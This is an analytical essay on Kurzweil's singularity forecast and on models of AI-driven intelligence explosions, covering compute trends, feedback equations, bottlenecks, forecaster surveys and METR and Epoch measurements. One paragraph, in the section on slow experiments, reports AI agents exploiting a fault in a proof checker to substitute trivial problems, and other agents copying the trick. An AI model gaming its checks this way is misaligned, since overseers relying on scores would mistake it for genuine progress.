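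The table shows when $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second at various steady doubling times. One column starts from Kurzweil's forecast for the early 2030s, and the other starts from his data for 2023, which *Halfway to the Singularity* puts at about 10¹⁴ calculations per second.

| Doubling time | Starting from 10¹⁷ in 2032 | Starting from 10¹⁴ in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 months | 2045 | 2040 |
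| 12 months | 2062 | 2063 |
| 16 months | 2072 | 2076 |
| 24 months | 2092 | 2103 |

If prices have followed the 16-month trend since 2023, $1,000 buys roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second in 2026. The formula gives 10¹⁷ for the same year, about 200 times more.

The shortfall could also grow. *Halfway to the Singularity* projects that $1,000 will buy only 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2045, and 10¹⁹ at most. The upper figure follows from the 16-month trend. The lower ones require the doubling time to lengthen to between three and seven years, and the essay doesn't explain why it should. The shortfall could shrink if AI that improves AI sped up chip design, but that argument is separate from the trend in Kurzweil's charts.

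One independent estimate does show the kind of acceleration Kurzweil needs. *Halfway to the Singularity* cites Martin Hilbert and Priscila López's estimates of the world's total computing capacity, which grew 42-fold from 1986 to 1993, 81-fold from 1993 to 2000 and 130-fold from 2000 to 2007, so the doubling time fell from about 16 months to 12. If the acceleration continued, yearly production of computing capacity would reach 10³⁵ calculations per second by the mid-2040s, as Kurzweil says. But the growth partly reflects people buying more computers, and the latest figure is almost twenty years old.

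More spending alone could not preserve the 2045 date. At the 16-month trend, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁹ calculations per second in 2045. Building 10³⁵ calculations per second of capacity in a year would cost 10¹⁹ dollars, roughly 100,000 times today's world economy.

AI Impacts raises a different objection, that Kurzweil compares the computers made in one year with all living brains when he should count every computer in use. It considers this a minor gap, and a rough calculation supports this. If the world spends the same amount every year, the computing it buys doubles every 16 months, and no computer ever wears out, the total is only about two and a half times the latest year's output. Counting all of it would bring the date forward by less than two years.

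The choice of a billion matters much more. AI Impacts cannot see why the events of the mid-2040s would transform human life if those of the early 2030s would not, though it allows that a billion might be an upper limit, a point by which something disruptive should have happened. *Halfway to the Singularity* also notes that Kurzweil never explains why he chose a billion instead of a million or a trillion. At 16 months per doubling, choosing a million would move the date 13 years earlier, and choosing a trillion would move it 13 years later.

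The measured trend therefore weakens Kurzweil's date more than the general idea of a transformation. On that trend, a trillion dollars a year would buy as much computing as all human brains by about 2036, and about 100 times as much by 2045. Kurzweil's date of 2045 is too late if matching all human brains is enough to transform human life, and about 30 years too early if the transformation requires a billion times as much computing. We cannot tell from the price of computing which threshold is right, because that depends on what people and machines do with the calculations.

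### How much computing a brain needs

All these comparisons use Kurzweil's estimate of a brain's computing power, which he has reached in several ways. In 2001, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

In 2005 Kurzweil also estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from small parts that researchers had simulated. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, estimated that the retina detects edges and movements ten million times a second, and that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 75,000 times heavier than the part of the retina that does this, so the whole brain would need about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Similar reasoning from models of the hearing system and the cerebellum gave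 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. Kurzweil settled on 10¹⁶ to be cautious.

These figures assume that a computer only has to reproduce what each region does. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* puts the figure at 10¹⁹ if the computer has to imitate the detailed behaviour of every neuron and connection. The methods agree only loosely, and scaling up by weight or number of neurons assumes that the brain regions responsible for reasoning work much like those that process sights and sounds.

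Kurzweil argues that such errors hardly matter, because they "only shift the prediction by a relatively small number of years". In 2005 he calculated that if the brain needed a thousand times more computing than he thought, the Singularity would arrive about eight years later. A factor of a thousand is ten doublings, so he assumed each would take less than ten months. At 16 months per doubling, the delay would be 13 years. The next table starts from 10¹⁴ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2023 and uses the 16-month trend.

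| Calculations per second in one brain | Basis of the estimate | $1,000 buys one brain's worth | $1,000 buys ten billion brains' worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | Scaling up from the retina | 2023 | 2067 |
| 10¹⁶ | Kurzweil's usual figure | 2032 | 2076 |
| 10¹⁹ | Imitating neurons in detail | 2045 | 2089 |

Although the estimates differ by a factor of 100,000, the dates in each column differ by only 22 years. That is still longer than the time left until 2045, so the uncertainty is substantial for this forecast.

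### Software and the date 2029

Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that hardware as powerful as a brain is "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level AI, because somebody must also create the software. In 2005 he expected that $1,000 would buy the hardware by around 2020, with help from specialised chips and idle computers on the internet. He expected the software to take about a decade longer, which puts human-level AI at the end of the 2020s.

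Kurzweil expected the software to come mainly from studying the brain. Researchers would scan brains in ever finer detail, work out what each region computes, and reproduce those computations on much faster hardware. He thought the brain's design must be fairly compact, because the human genome contains only about a billion bytes and much of it is repetitive. He estimated that the initial design would fit into 100 million bytes, about the size of Microsoft Word at the time, although learning makes an adult brain far more complex. He cited Lloyd Watts's computer model of part of the human hearing system as an early success. He expected that by around 2030, billions of robots no larger than blood cells would scan living brains from inside.

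He based the timing on more exponential trends. According to AI Impacts' summary of his argument, the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were both doubling about once a year, and working models followed soon after the data. But AI Impacts points out that he never measured in years how quickly the software itself was progressing, so his argument does not show that it would be ready in time. Twice as much scanner data does not necessarily give neuroscientists twice as much understanding, and Kurzweil had no unit for understanding comparable to calculations per dollar.

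AI then advanced by a different route, through large language models, which are neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text. A training program adjusts the strengths of a network's connections to improve its predictions. The designers took the general idea of connected units from the brain but did not copy the brain region by region. Kurzweil now attributes AI's startling progress to new algorithms and large collections of data. He says an advantage of neural networks is that they allow people "to solve problems without understanding them".

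This removes his original reason for the extra decade. If an AI matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks in 2029, his date will have been right, but not because of progress in brain scanning.

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil called copying the brain the "most compelling scenario", but he also suggested that neural networks combined with other methods could learn from written documents. He predicted that computers would read and understand text on their own by the 2010s, and that people could then have them read "all of the world's literature". Companies later trained language models much as he described, although this happened a little later than he predicted.

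A more general version of Kurzweil's argument still applies even though the route to AI has changed. As computing gets cheaper, researchers can afford to try methods that used to be impractical, and eventually one of them works. This is plausible, and the success of language models supports it. But it can predict only a rough period, not a specific year, because nobody knows in advance how much computing the successful method will need. The brain estimate doesn't provide that number, because it measures the calculations per second needed to run a finished mind. Training a model requires a total number of calculations, which a company can spread over many chips and several months.

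A company can also buy more chips instead of waiting for them to become cheaper. Kurzweil reports that in 2023 a Google Cloud system could perform about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, more than even his highest estimate for a brain. His forecast of how much computing $1,000 would buy that year was about 100 times too high, but this barely affects his date for human-level AI, because the leading developers spend far more than $1,000 on computing. The error matters much more for his 2045 prediction, which requires a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

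The shift from studying the brain to building language models also leaves a gap in the argument for 2045. Detailed knowledge of the brain would have helped engineers connect people to machines as well as build human-level AI, and language models do not provide that knowledge. Kurzweil expects people to begin connecting the outer layer of their brains to computers in the 2030s. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, the necessary interface would have between a few million and a few tens of millions of channels. The 2045 calculation is based only on computing power and leaves no time to invent such a device, test it in patients or persuade healthy people to have one.

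## Whether AI that improves AI would make progress explode

If computing keeps getting cheaper at its recent rate, it will not reach the level Kurzweil chose for 2045 until the 2070s. AI could close that gap by speeding up research on chips and software, especially if each improvement made the next come sooner. Good described this process in 1965 as an intelligence explosion. Whether it would happen depends on how much the extra research improves AI and how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

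### The feedback loop

Only a few thousand people do research on the most advanced AI systems, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper by 22 researchers, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Once an AI system can do this work, a company can run many copies of it and add the equivalent of millions of researchers. When the copies find ways to make AI better and more efficient, the same chips can run more copies, or smarter ones, which then look for further improvements. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so later ones may take more work.

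A short equation combines the two effects:

dA/dt = c · A^p

Here A is the ability of AI systems, measured, for example, by how much research they can do on a given set of chips. Its rate of growth is dA/dt, c sets the starting pace, and the exponent p determines how strongly present ability affects further progress. If p is below 1, ability keeps growing but each doubling takes longer than the last. If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is above 1, growth is hyperbolic and ability becomes infinite at a finite date.

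The table starts with A = 1 and c = 0.5 a year.

| Years | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 12 | 32 |
| 8 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

The three values are so close after two years that a modest measurement error could hide the differences between them, but after ten years one is 32 and another is infinite.

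In practice an observer doesn't know c either, which makes the problem worse. If c is 0.453 and p is 1.2, ability after two years is 2.7, the same as in the exponential case, and the two curves never differ by more than 3% during those two years. But by the tenth year the exponential curve has reached 148, while the other has reached about 139,000 and will become infinite a year later.

### What the exponent might be

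Economists derive p from a longer equation, dA/dt = c · A^(1−β) · E^λ, where E is research labour, λ measures how much additional labour helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, labour grows in proportion to A and p equals 1 + λ − β, so progress explodes if λ is larger than β.

Researchers usually estimate the ratio λ/β, called r. If ability and research labour have both grown at steady rates, r is the number of times ability doubled for each doubling of labour. Once AI does the research, doubling ability also doubles the labour, so progress accelerates if r is above 1.

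董's article on the September paper, *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* ("The first paper on self-improvement by Hinton, the 'godfather of AI'"), reports central estimates of r between about 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) goes through one of the September paper's calculations, in which AI ability first doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at the original pace takes about five weeks. If the pattern never broke, ability would become infinite after 19 months.

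These figures depend on r, which nobody knows well. Li and colleagues quote a 90% range of 0.73 to 2.09, which includes values that imply explosive growth and values that imply slowing growth. Karthik Tadepalli's result is similarly uncertain in GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which treats AI research as a collection of tasks. More capable AI can take over more of the tasks, while more efficient AI does more work on the tasks it already does. With chips and human researchers held constant, an explosion happens only if both kinds of progress are fast enough. Tadepalli estimates that capability is probably improving fast enough but that efficiency is close to the borderline. An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations.

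AI could improve chip technology and chip production as well as software, and Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes a separate feedback loop through each. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several sectors and includes the extra research that higher output funds. With software research fully automated and 5% of the work in other sectors automated, the model reaches a singularity within six years.

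### Random discoveries and early warning

The equation gives a single date for the explosion, but discoveries come at irregular times. Li and colleagues therefore replaced its smooth growth with separate ideas that arrive at random, each multiplying AI ability by the same factor. Ideas tend to arrive faster as AI becomes more capable. They proved that in this model the explosion is certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise, so chance affects only its timing.

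The spread of the dates depends on whether progress consists of many small ideas or a few large ones. Li and colleagues also calculated how soon an observer could distinguish accelerating progress from steady exponential progress, with at most a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other. The table uses their example, in which r is about 1.39.

| Each idea multiplies ability by | 90% range for the explosion, in months | Average months until the observer can tell | Average months left after that |
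|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 15.5 to 17.9 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 1.1 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

The observer has most of a year left to respond if progress comes in small steps, but about a week if it comes in tenfold leaps. Real observers would do worse, because Li and colleagues assume that their observer sees every idea as it arrives and knows in advance the starting pace and how much each idea would speed up the next. In practice, companies publish models and papers, and nobody can say exactly which of them count as ideas.

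The uncertainty about when the explosion will come shrinks only in proportion to the expected wait. If each idea doubles ability, a forecaster who knows r exactly expects the explosion in 19 months, give or take seven. When the expected wait has fallen to 1.9 months, the margin is 0.7 months.

Uncertainty about r has an even larger effect. Li and colleagues tried a spread of values matching the range of 0.73 to 2.09, and r was above 1 in 74% of cases. In those cases the median wait for an explosion was 17 months, but 15% of the waits were longer than five years and 7% were longer than ten. The average wait was infinite, because the explosion takes extremely long to arrive when r is only slightly above 1. A forecaster could therefore be certain that an explosion is coming and still have no meaningful average date for it. Li and colleagues present these numbers to illustrate the mathematics,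 not as forecasts of AI.

### How long each round takes

Training and testing each new AI system takes time, even if an earlier AI system helped to improve it. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), calls the time for one round of improvement the "generation time". He proves that, however large the improvement in each round, progress in separate rounds cannot become infinite by any date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

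In an example from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, computers double in speed every two years, and AI then takes over the work of improving them. The next doubling takes one year because the AI researchers run twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. Including the first two-year doubling, the times add up to four years, at which point speed becomes infinite. But if every doubling takes at least, say, one month, only a finite number fit into any finite period, and speed never becomes infinite.

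Such a minimum seems likely. Designing a new technology for making chips can take decades, and improving a model's main training takes months. AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but Ord expects those gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

This rules out a mathematical singularity, but progress could still be extremely fast. Li and colleagues found that if each improvement takes three months to come into use and r is about 1.39, the total number of times ability has doubled will itself eventually double about every six months. Ord's Forethought paper suggests a less extreme course, in which progress accelerates while AI takes over the research, then settles into a faster exponential, and finally levels off as AI approaches some limit. Even if AI did nothing more than make research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress.

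Ord also shows that without strong assumptions about the formula, nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from measurements over a limited period. Suppose ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. This is faster than exponential, but if the monthly rate keeps rising by the same amount, ability never becomes infinite. Whether ability becomes infinite depends on later growth, which an observer can't have measured yet.

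### World population and 13 November 2026

A prediction of this kind has already failed. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to estimates of world population over two thousand years. According to Li and colleagues, the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

The fit had a plausible mechanism. More people produce more inventions, which produce more food, which supports more people. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found in 1993 that the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size over the past million years, which means p was about 2 in the feedback equation.

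The world had about three billion people in 1960. A hyperbola that passes through that figure and becomes infinite on the predicted date gives 7.6 billion people for 2000 and 200 billion for November 2025. The actual populations were just over six billion and about 8.3 billion. The growth rate peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s, within a decade of the prediction, and has since fallen below 1%.

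The main reason was that people had fewer children. Women had about five on average in 1960 and have just over two today. Parents chose smaller families as fewer children died, more girls went to school, people moved to cities and contraception spread. Inventions and food production kept increasing, but people used the gains to live better instead of raising more children. The loop broke because higher output no longer led to faster population growth, a change that nothing in two thousand years of data had indicated.

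The corresponding link for AI is from better AI to more AI research. Companies can copy software whenever they have chips to run it on, so this link may be stronger than the one between food and children. But companies choose how to use their chips, and may prefer to serve customers or work on safety. In the model of Li and colleagues, diverting a fixed share of AI workers from research on AI ability only delays the explosion, while diverting a growing share prevents it. At their central values, diverting 47% of the workers once AI was ten times as capable as today, and 85% once it was a thousand times as capable, would turn the explosion into exponential growth.

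### The complexity brake and harder ideas

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011 that scientific progress tends to slow itself down. The more researchers learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge and complicated theories they need to go further. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake". They thought human-level AI would require a deep understanding of the mind, which faster computers alone could not supply. They expected that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

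Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that month. He repeated his argument from the genome's small size, and said that Allen had mistaken the brain's many connections for complexity of design. He also denied that software lags behind hardware. Between 1988 and 2003, the time needed to solve a standard production-planning problem fell by a factor of about 43 million. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000.

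Language models have since answered part of Allen's objection without copying the brain, which makes Kurzweil's argument about the genome less relevant. His point about algorithms has held up better. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a survey by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, estimates that the computing needed for a given level of AI performance has fallen about threefold a year over the past decade. But the number of AI researchers also grew, so these gains don't show that ideas stayed equally easy to find.

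The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured this problem in several industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) and found that research effort was rising sharply while research productivity was falling. To keep doubling computer chip density every two years, the industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In a review for the OECD with the same title, Clancy noted considerable agreement about what such data show, despite an intense debate.

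This supports Allen's general point, but it doesn't settle whether AI research would explode. Eighteen is just over four doublings, and chip density doubled about twenty times over the roughly four decades compared. That makes r about 5, so ideas can become much harder to find while r stays well above 1. Estimates of r for AI software already account for research getting harder, so a critic who accepts one shouldn't count that difficulty again. But r may still fall as the easier ideas run out.

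Genewein and colleagues answer that an AI workforce can grow much faster than a human one. A company could run about 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. They also expect "effective compute", which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of software, to grow about tenfold a year. At that rate, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost in just over a year. This comparison somewhat favors their argument, because the chip industry spread its 18-fold increase over decades. Faster research would also use up the easy ideas faster, so the next increase would have to come sooner.

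### Chips, energy and slow experiments

Adding researchers helps less if they are all waiting for the same computers. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and larger experiments need more chips and electricity. Economists describe this with a formula in which labour and computing power can only partly replace each other. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* applies this formula to AI research with computing power held fixed. Progress then approaches a maximum speed, no matter how many researchers a company adds or how clever they are.

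The maximum speedup depends mainly on how well labour can replace computing, which the formula represents as ρ. If labour and computing have equal weight and ρ is −0.2, a thousand times more researchers make progress about 10 times faster, a million times more make it about 24 times faster, and no number of researchers can make it more than 32 times faster. If ρ is −1, the limit is only twice the original speed. Neither value allows infinitely fast progress, but a 32-fold speedup would still fit more than a decade of research into five months.

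Energy, factories and money also limit how quickly companies can add chips. Genewein and colleagues note that even with enough chips, moving data between them can become the main delay. Physical experiments take time too, and thinking faster does not speed up a chemical reaction. The usual answer is that better researchers need fewer experiments, choose them more carefully and find cheaper ways to run them. AI can also generate training data and simulate some experiments. Genewein and colleagues list such remedies for each obstacle, but do not claim to know which obstacles would only slow progress and which would stop it.

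A feedback loop in which AI improves AI needs some way to tell whether each new system is better, and tests designed by people become less useful as AI surpasses human ability. In one experiment, AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a fault in the automatic proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and other agents copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Researchers who trusted the checker's scores would have mistaken the trick for rapid progress.

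Another possible obstacle is that present AI learns mainly from concepts people have already worked out. Genewein and colleagues doubt that a model trained only on knowledge from before Newton could arrive at general relativity. If AI has to form new concepts by observing the physical world, its progress may depend on the speed of experiments. They suggest that even then, large groups of AI systems might far exceed human ability without any single system doing so.

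### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

The philosopher David Thorstad brought several of these objections together in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He disputes the hypothesis that self-improving AI would become more intelligent at an accelerating rate for a long time, until it was far more intelligent than people. He considers sustained acceleration an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence. He objects that ideas become harder to find, the slowest part of the research holds up the rest, and physical limits eventually apply. He finds that the best-known arguments for the hypothesis, by the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, do not provide enough evidence to overcome these objections.

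Thorstad also argues that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. For example, computing power grew exponentially for decades, but this raised chess programs' ratings by roughly the same number of points each year.

Ord's discussion of how to measure intelligence provides a reply to Thorstad's chess example. The rating scale is logarithmic, with each additional 400 points multiplying a player's odds of winning by ten. A program that gains the same number of points every year improves linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent. Neither scale is clearly the true measure of chess ability, let alone of intelligence. This considerably weakens Thorstad's example, but it equally weakens any claim that AI progress is exponential if the claim doesn't specify what was measured.

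Thorstad's demand for evidence is harder to answer, at least for the strong hypothesis he describes. Genewein and colleagues agree that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption, and they expect obstacles to bend the curve into an S-shape long before it reaches infinity. But they say nobody knows where the curve would bend. Even a brief explosion could matter, since the nine doublings in the September paper's calculation multiply ability by 512. Thorstad's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that progress would accelerate for a very long time, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could accelerate for a year or two.

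Genewein and colleagues conclude that researchers understand the feedback loop poorly. They say self-improvement might stall, or the resources it needs might grow too fast to sustain, but they consider it a strong assumption that hundreds of thousands of AI researchers would make almost no difference. They propose looking for scaling laws of self-improvement, which are formulas that would use early data to predict when progress will flatten out and at what level. Ord's result suggests that such formulas would be hard to trust far beyond the data.

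### What forecasters expected

AI companies already use AI for much of this research, and Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI completed 26% of the company's AI research and development work with only high-level supervision. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers see such use as the beginning of Good's feedback loop, while others see it as a move to better tools, much like spreadsheets replacing paper.

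In 2025 METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on many subjects. The forecasters estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That would be a threefold acceleration, far short of an explosion.

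The median expert gave this acceleration a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When both groups were asked to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, so the superforecasters came close to the experts, whose forecast barely changed. Supposing instead that a panel of experts had agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the surveyed experts thought the acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

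The two groups disagreed more about the consequences. METR asked about extreme events such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, or world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probabilities were above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The survey had 18 participants, and some seem to have understood the questions differently, so it is better evidence of what people disagreed about than of how likely the acceleration is.

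Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a larger panel's forecasts, made in November and December 2025, of measurable outcomes such as AI's performance on difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of one set of these problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The experts therefore underestimated progress in programming, but programming is only part of AI research, and the result doesn't show whether r is above 1.

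The median expert on the panel also expected the world's largest data centres to have a combined power capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. If that is right, capacity will grow about 2.6-fold in six years, and an explosion in AI progress in that time would have to come mainly from better software and more efficient chips.

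## Whether AI progress is speeding up

AI has improved fast since 2024, but an intelligence explosion would require it to improve faster and faster. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 point to some acceleration in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. AI does worse on open-ended work, and nobody has measured its performance there for long enough to know the trend.

### Fast progress and accelerating progress

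Progress can be fast with a steady doubling time, but it accelerates only if the doubling time shrinks. Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2029 could come true without acceleration if the doubling time is short enough.

Researchers usually compare AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scores from 0% to 100%. A model that almost solves the tasks and one that can't begin them can both score 0%, while a model that only just manages every task gets the same 100% as one that could do far harder work. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that models now pass through the informative middle of the scale so quickly that a single benchmark can't reveal a long-run trend.

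Scores can be misleading even in the middle of their range. In the table, a model's ability rises by one unit every quarter, and its score is 1/(1 + e^(−ability)), a common formula relating test scores to ability.

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Score | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |

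Ability rose at the same pace throughout the two years. Over the first year, the quarterly gains are still 3, 7, 15 and 23 points, which looks like rapid acceleration. They shrink again over the second year, so progress seems to be ending.

One of the largest jumps in AI scores in 2026 was on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of small game-like environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March, people could solve every environment and the best AI models scored below 1%. In November, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported a score of 70.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, and 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Both scores come from the standard test setup. Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

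The jump on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, was just as large. The best model scored about 5% when Epoch launched it in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version. OpenAI had paid for much of FrontierMath's development, so it had an interest in the benchmark as well as the score.

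These jumps show that progress was fast, but not that it was accelerating, because two dates give only an average speed and scores are so close to the maximum that further measurements would show little. Scores on new benchmarks also start near zero because their makers choose tasks that current models fail.

### METR's time horizon

METR uses a length of time instead of a percentage score. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long those tasks take humans. This measure has no fixed ceiling as long as METR can find longer tasks.

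AI Engineer's account of a talk on the method describes three sets of tasks. The shortest are problems that even a model from 2019 might solve, such as deciding which of four files contains passwords when one is called passwords.txt. The second set contains software tasks that require the AI to use tools and work through a problem on its own. The third contains open-ended machine learning research problems that are difficult even for leading experts.

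METR has skilled people attempt the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here P is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If h is 12 hours and k is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a company can rely on the model for 12 hours' worth of work. The 12 hours is also the time a person would need, and the model may finish much sooner.

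Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that horizons grew from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to about three hours for GPT-5, which is more than eight doublings between 2022 and 2025. METR estimates the doubling time by plotting the leading models' horizons on a logarithmic axis against their release dates and fitting a straight line. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the results from its original tasks with those from a larger set.

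| Models released | Doubling time with 170 tasks | Doubling time with 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 197 days |
| 2023 to 2025 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 to 2025 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time is shorter in each more recent period. If growth had been steady, the three rows would be about the same. The horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, and about 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

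The speed-up is probably real, but its size is uncertain. On the larger set of tasks, the margin of error for the doubling time from 2023 to 2025 is 107 to 161 days, just below the 162 to 223 days that METR gives for the whole period on the original tasks. The figures since 2024 rest on few models, and METR gives no margin of error for them. The trend also looked steeper after METR changed the set of tasks, because its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

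Earlier readings of the data were more cautious. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. He had thought much larger training runs might produce a sudden leap in 2025, but concluded that progress had been only somewhat faster than before.

### Doubts about the longest tasks

The tasks are now almost too easy to measure the latest models. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had an estimated horizon of five hours and 20 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. But the margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, more than three and a half doublings. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the model succeeded on so much of the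 test that it became hard to tell different levels of ability apart.

METR is also least certain about how long the long tasks take people. In its larger set, 31 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, but only five of those times come from timing people, and the other 26 are estimates. If METR's times for all the long tasks were twice the true ones, the newest horizons could be up to twice as long as they should be. That is about four months of progress if horizons double every 131 days. An error of that size would hardly affect the long-run trend, but it could make progress seem to have sped up recently, or hide a real speedup.

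Errors in the time estimates for short tasks can also distort the trend. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) mentions another set of programming tasks whose estimates left out the time needed to learn the existing code. This omission makes a large difference for short tasks, so it would make early models' horizons look too short and the growth since then look too fast.

In November 2026, METR addressed the shortage of long tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) assessed public models on abilities that matter for AI research, and its full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities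 were still growing exponentially. This is good evidence that progress hadn't levelled off, but continued exponential growth doesn't show that it was accelerating further.

### Epoch AI's capability index

Epoch AI gets around the ceiling by combining many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The statistical method estimates an ability for every model and a difficulty for every benchmark at the same time:

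score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one links the two, so Epoch can compare an old model with a new one even if no single benchmark suits both.

The scale has no natural zero, since adding ten points to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. A model with 160 points therefore isn't "twice as capable" as one with 80. Researchers look for a change in the number of points models gain per year.

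The overall index also doesn't show how models differ between subjects. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 with 167.

Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI ability and found it in three. Those three mostly test programming and mathematics, which companies have worked hard on because answers can be checked automatically. This suits reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Epoch found no acceleration on the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, which gives models unusual machine learning problems to solve without external tools. It could have missed one, because it had only about a year of data from before the first reasoning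 models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

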